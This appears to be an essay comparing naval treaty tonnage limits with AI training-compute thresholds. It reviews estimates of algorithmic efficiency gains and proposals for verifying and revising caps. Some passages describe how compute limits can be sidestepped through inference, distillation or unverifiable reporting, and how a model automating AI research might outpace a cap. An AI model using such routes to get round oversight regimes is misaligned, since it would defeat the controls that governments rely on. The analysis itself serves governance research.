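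The treaties and tight budgets also slowed innovation by reducing shipbuilding. Naval Gazing says that the long gap in battleship construction badly damaged Britain's private yards, and that Admiral Beatty had argued at Washington for continued building at a slower pace. In the United States, the contractors for six new cruisers had to share a drawing office in Philadelphia because there were too few trained draughtsmen to staff one at each yard. Two of the great destroyer yards had closed for lack of work. One American writer doubted that the country could still build a destroyer to match those of its rivals after another ten years without new ones.

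## The comparison with training compute as a measure of AI capability

Some laws on artificial intelligence use computation as a measure, much as the naval treaties used tonnage, and several proposed treaties would cap it. Computation goes out of date as a measure far faster than tonnage did. By a common estimate, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, five years after a fixed cap took effect, developers could train models under it that would originally have needed about 243 times as much computation. Over the same period, a warship of fixed displacement would gain about 8 per cent in payload at 1.6 per cent a year, the rate in the simplest of the naval calculations. The weakest part of this comparison is the assumption that progress would continue at the same rate under a cap.

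### Why regulators count training compute

Developers train an AI model by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well on its training data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, and formulas called scaling laws describe the relationship.

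Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, give several other reasons for regulators to use training compute. No developer can train a model without it. Developers can estimate the amount before training, and regulators can verify it afterwards. Large amounts cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold spares small companies and universities. Displacement had most of the same advantages. For example, designers could calculate it before construction began.

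The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The model's developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). An American executive order of 2023 required reports on models above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's legislature passed a bill that combined the same threshold with a minimum cost of $100 million, but the governor vetoed it.

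These measures all use training compute to identify which models need more scrutiny, without limiting how much compute a developer may use. Some treaty proposals would ban training above a threshold, which is much closer to the 10,000-ton limit.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes a regime of this kind, in which states would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, and restrict research that could undermine the threshold. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose researchers have also drafted a similar agreement. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, two of his colleagues, Scher and Thiergart (2024), treat training compute as a stand-in for risk. They suggest that a better agreement might require developers to show that each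 system is safe, but think the science of AI safety is too undeveloped to specify such a rule.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets from each unit of training compute. It rises when developers find better training methods or better data. If a new method achieves the same result with half the compute, efficiency has doubled.

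"Effective compute" is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts its growth at about tenfold a year. Each year, chips deliver 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, spending on them grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. A regulator who counts FLOP captures the growth from chips and spending but misses the threefold gain from algorithms.

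That factor goes back to a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a scaling law for a model's prediction error *L*:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β.

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data, and *E* is the error that no model can remove. The researchers then treated each year's progress as if it increased *N* and *D*, and looked for the rate of increase that best fitted the results of real models.

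*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that, across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction a year, which most writers round to 3. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to a yearly reduction of between 6.3-fold and 1.8-fold.

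Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, later used a different method. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then related each model's capability *C* to its training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*.

The slope *k* measures how much capability rises when developers put more compute into the same method, and *b* rises when the method or data improves. The researchers estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation shared a training recipe but differed in size. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

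e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

This estimate depends heavily on *k*. The first two Llama generations give factors of 5 and 4, but the third gives 20, and the researchers could not explain why. Their full range is 1 to 50. The central estimate rose to 9 when they looked only at the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025) gives a much higher figure. It estimates that the compute needed to match an earlier model fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025, including the further training that developers give a model after its main training run. Catching up is easier than leading, since later developers can copy published methods and learn from the output of stronger models. One commenter on the copy posted to the forum LessWrong thought that 16-fold to 26-fold was reasonable,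 or slightly high, for the falling cost of a benchmark score, but an overestimate of catch-up progress itself.

The catch-up rate is arguably more relevant to a regulator who wants to keep a dangerous capability out of reach, because it shows how soon other developers can reach that capability with training compute below the threshold.

Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures how quickly the price of running openly available models falls at a given benchmark score. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it puts algorithmic progress at about 3-fold a year. Because this figure is for running models, its agreement with the 2024 figure for training only partly confirms the latter. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed.

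*The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data. Relaxing some statistical assumptions could, according to the paper, change estimates of that progress almost tenfold. A compute threshold misses the gain whether it comes from data or algorithms.

### Gains that depend on scale

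Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found strong evidence against this. They tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 study implied for 2012 to 2023 by training small models with and without individual innovations and measuring how much compute each innovation saved.

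Most innovations saved little compute. Together they gave a small model a 7.9-fold efficiency gain over an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads text one piece at a time. Multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so some of the improvements overlapped.

The gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers, the design behind almost all current language models, grew with scale. In the researchers' experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating from these results gives a 352-fold advantage at about 10²² FLOP, the researchers' trend figure for notable models in 2023, though the most capable models that year used far more compute.

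| Source of the gain, at about 10²² FLOP | Factor |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 |
| Innovations that save the same share at any scale | 2.6 |
| Total | About 3,360 |

The total works out to a factor of 2.1 a year. Measured logarithmically, 88 per cent of it comes from the two changes whose value depended on scale. The total is still smaller than the 2024 study's figure by a factor of 6.5, and better data or many small innovations may account for the rest. The extrapolation is also long, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters.

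This matters for a cap because some of the apparent past progress in efficiency came from using more compute with methods developers already had. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that efficiency would have seemed to rise much less if compute had not grown.

If a cap stopped training runs from growing and nobody found another method like the transformer, the only further efficiency gains would come from innovations that work at any scale. Their 2.6-fold gain averages 9 per cent a year if it was spread over 2012 to 2023, or 17 per cent a year if it all came after 2017. At those rates, efficiency would rise between 1.5-fold and 2.2-fold in five years.

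That is a pessimistic estimate of progress under a cap. It leaves out better data, and one new architecture could produce a large gain even with compute fixed. But it shows that researchers cannot assume the past rate of progress would continue if compute stopped growing.

### Five years under a fixed limit

The table shows what each estimate would mean if it held for five years.

| Estimate | What it measures | Factor per year | After five years |
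|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training with data and model size fixed | 1.6 | 10 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023, rebuilt from separate innovations | 2.1 | 41 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language models, 2012–2023 | About 3 | 243 |
| Ho and colleagues | The most capable models | About 6 | About 7,800 |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 1 million–780 million |

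If training efficiency improves 3-fold a year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP five years from now would do the work of 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP today. A regulator with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to lower it to about 4 × 10²² FLOP to keep covering the same capability. The naval equivalent would be fitting the fighting power of a 10,000-ton cruiser into a 41-ton vessel.

At 1.6 per cent a year, the naval gain over the same five years is 8 per cent. At the top of the likely range, it is 22 per cent. At 3-fold a year, AI developers gain 8 per cent in less than four weeks.

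However, on the scale that Ho and colleagues built, capability rises only with the logarithm of effective compute, so a 243-fold increase adds 0.168 × ln 243, or about 0.9 points. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scores 1.60 and its GPT-5 (2025) scores 2.65. Under a fixed cap, models could therefore improve in five years by a little less than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If effective compute grew 6-fold a year, they could improve by almost one and a half times that difference.

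These gains are far smaller than the raw multiples suggest, but in practice they are still much larger than the naval ones, because a cruiser with 8 per cent more guns and armour is recognisably the same kind of ship.

### What the two measures share

Tonnage and training compute both measure something builders need, and regulating either gives builders a reason to use less of it. A developer who trains a model just below 10²⁵ FLOP avoids the EU's presumption of systemic risk. But developers would want to save compute even without regulation because it is expensive, just as navies wanted lighter destroyers for their speed. The thresholds therefore probably explain little of the progress in saving compute so far.

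Shipbuilders and AI developers can also shift weight or computation into categories the rules do not count. The Washington treaty left out fuel, and compute thresholds leave out inference, the computation needed to run a model after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that neither the EU threshold nor the revoked American order counted inference.

A model that generates many answers and chooses the best, or works through a problem in long written steps, can make up for less training. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that 10²⁴ FLOP of training plus heavy inference might match a capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ FLOP of training. But users pay for the extra inference every time they use the model.

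Distillation is another way to keep compute out of a model's total. A developer trains a large model and then uses its output to teach a smaller one, which can become more capable than its own training compute would suggest. The smaller model may fall below the threshold unless the rules add the large model's compute to its total. Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their data for this reason. A naval analyst faced the same difficulty with the Yubari, whose armour served as part of the hull's structure but was listed under another heading.

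In both cases, outsiders have depended heavily on figures from the builder. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain, which takes a voluntary approach, all lack an independent technical way to check reported training compute. Large training runs use a lot of electricity, but power consumption alone cannot distinguish them from other heavy computing such as climate simulation. Meters built into the chips might work better. By one estimate Ansari cites, chipmakers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have them.

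### Where the parallel fails

Physical limits on how much weight a ship can save kept Lillicrap's cruiser to about 2.5 times its original guns and armour. Training must also need some minimum amount of compute, but nobody knows what it is. If training efficiency triples every year, it rises 2.5-fold in ten months, and it has risen by a factor of thousands since 2012.

Improvements can also spread faster in AI than they did in shipbuilding. Shipyards had to train welders and build new ships, so even a navy with a better method replaced only a small part of its fleet each year. An AI developer can read about a new method and use it in the next training run.

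A finished model is even easier to copy than a method. According to Barnett, the best openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a few chips can run it. A navy that had broken up a battleship could show inspectors the scrap, but Barnett argues that a state that has trained a dangerous model may be unable to prove it has deleted every copy.

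AI systems may also speed up the research that makes the measure obsolete. A capable model can write code, run experiments and suggest changes to training methods, whereas a lighter cruiser did not help its designers make the next one lighter. Barnett worries that a model able to automate AI research could improve algorithms quickly using inference alone, which his proposed regime would otherwise permit. Restrictions on human researchers would then achieve much less.

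### Whether a cap would slow the research

Algorithmic research needs compute, because researchers have to train models to test their ideas. This is the main reason to think a cap might stay useful for longer than the five-year figures suggest.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this on 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. He estimated how much compute the inventors of each one had used, and how many of the 36 would have been possible under different compute caps. Researchers could have developed about half of them under a cap equal to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or under a cap of eight Nvidia H100 chips. A quarter of the 36 needed almost no training compute.

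He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. His figures count only the experiments that inventors published, which leaves out failures and later tests at larger scale, but researchers under a cap would probably use their compute more carefully. Among the innovations that needed substantial compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, so a given cap would restrict future research more than past research.

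Gundlach and colleagues are more inclined to think a cap would slow progress. A method whose advantage grows with scale may look unimpressive in a small test, and researchers without enough compute might abandon it.

The transformer supports both views. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/250,000 of the EU threshold, so a cap at that threshold would not have prevented its invention. But much of its advantage over LSTMs appeared only in far larger training runs. A cap on only the largest runs would probably still allow most inventions but reduce what developers gained from some of them. A much tighter cap that also covered experiments could slow invention too.

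### Ways to keep a threshold current

The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold as efficiency rises. A government could write a rate of decline into the rule, but estimates of efficiency gains are too far apart to choose a rate with confidence. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would fall after one year to 3.3 × 10²⁴ if efficiency rose 3-fold a year, and to 1.7 × 10²³ if it rose 60-fold. After two years, the two thresholds would differ by a factor of 400.

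Regulators also disagree with some of their advisers about the threshold's purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used for the largest models grows about 5-fold a year and that the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold has to rise if it is meant to single out only the leading models, but fall if it is meant to control a particular capability. One group of researchers that Ansari cites recommends raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP to single out the leading models.

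Another remedy is to let officials revise the compute threshold without passing a new law. The AI Act gives the European Commission this power but sets no formula or timetable. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes regular meetings of an expert panel. Any such panel would have to meet often. The Washington treaty called for a conference on technical developments after eight years, and at 3-fold a year, efficiency would rise more than 6,500-fold in that time.

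The panel would still need evidence to choose a new number. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest running a broad set of capability tests and lowering the threshold whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. They would add a safety margin because the tests are imprecise. Pistillo and colleagues want a threshold to prompt a closer examination of a model instead of settling whether it is dangerous.

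These tests would measure capability more directly than any count of compute, but a developer has to train an efficient model before anyone can discover that the threshold was too high. That delay may be acceptable when the model is only slightly better than expected, but lowering the threshold afterwards does not remove a dangerous model.

For this reason, Barnett would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. This would add to limits on compute, much as the naval treaties limited gun calibre as well as tonnage. Inspectors could track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. He thinks this might be feasible because relatively few people can advance the leading models, but a state could refuse inspectors access or hide a military programme. Without such restrictions, he expects controls on compute to fail eventually, for example if a single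 consumer graphics card became enough to train a dangerous model.

### The case against counting and capping

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole approach. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology and does not suit the "count-and-cap" methods of arms control. The same model can draft a legal document or help with a cyberattack, and an inspector would see no difference in the equipment. They think the United States should deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them, and develop AI as fast as possible. According to a note at the end of the article, the AI model Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section that contains this argument, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it.

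Training compute has more general uses than warships did. Cruisers had few uses outside war, so limiting them did little harm to the civilian economy. A cap on training compute, however, would also hold back models for medicine or engineering.

The claim that nobody can count or limit AI's inputs is weaker. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy depends on tracking chips well enough to keep them from China. They admit that current export controls leak, and cite a smuggling case in Singapore and Chinese organisations that sought restricted chips through cloud services. Such leaks would weaken both a treaty and export controls. Scher and Thiergart think that states could probably verify many kinds of agreement, using physical inspections in place of technology that does not yet exist. They assume strong political support and expect most of the technical methods to need years of development.

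Dodge and Hochberg also cite the Treaty of Versailles. They write that the Allies knew Germany was breaking it but lacked the will to act. A compute treaty could fail in the same way. Germany's Admiral Graf Spee exceeded her declared tonnage by 23 per cent, which was worth more than several years of naval progress. But if algorithms improve 3-fold a year, exceeding a compute cap by 23 per cent gains a developer about ten weeks.
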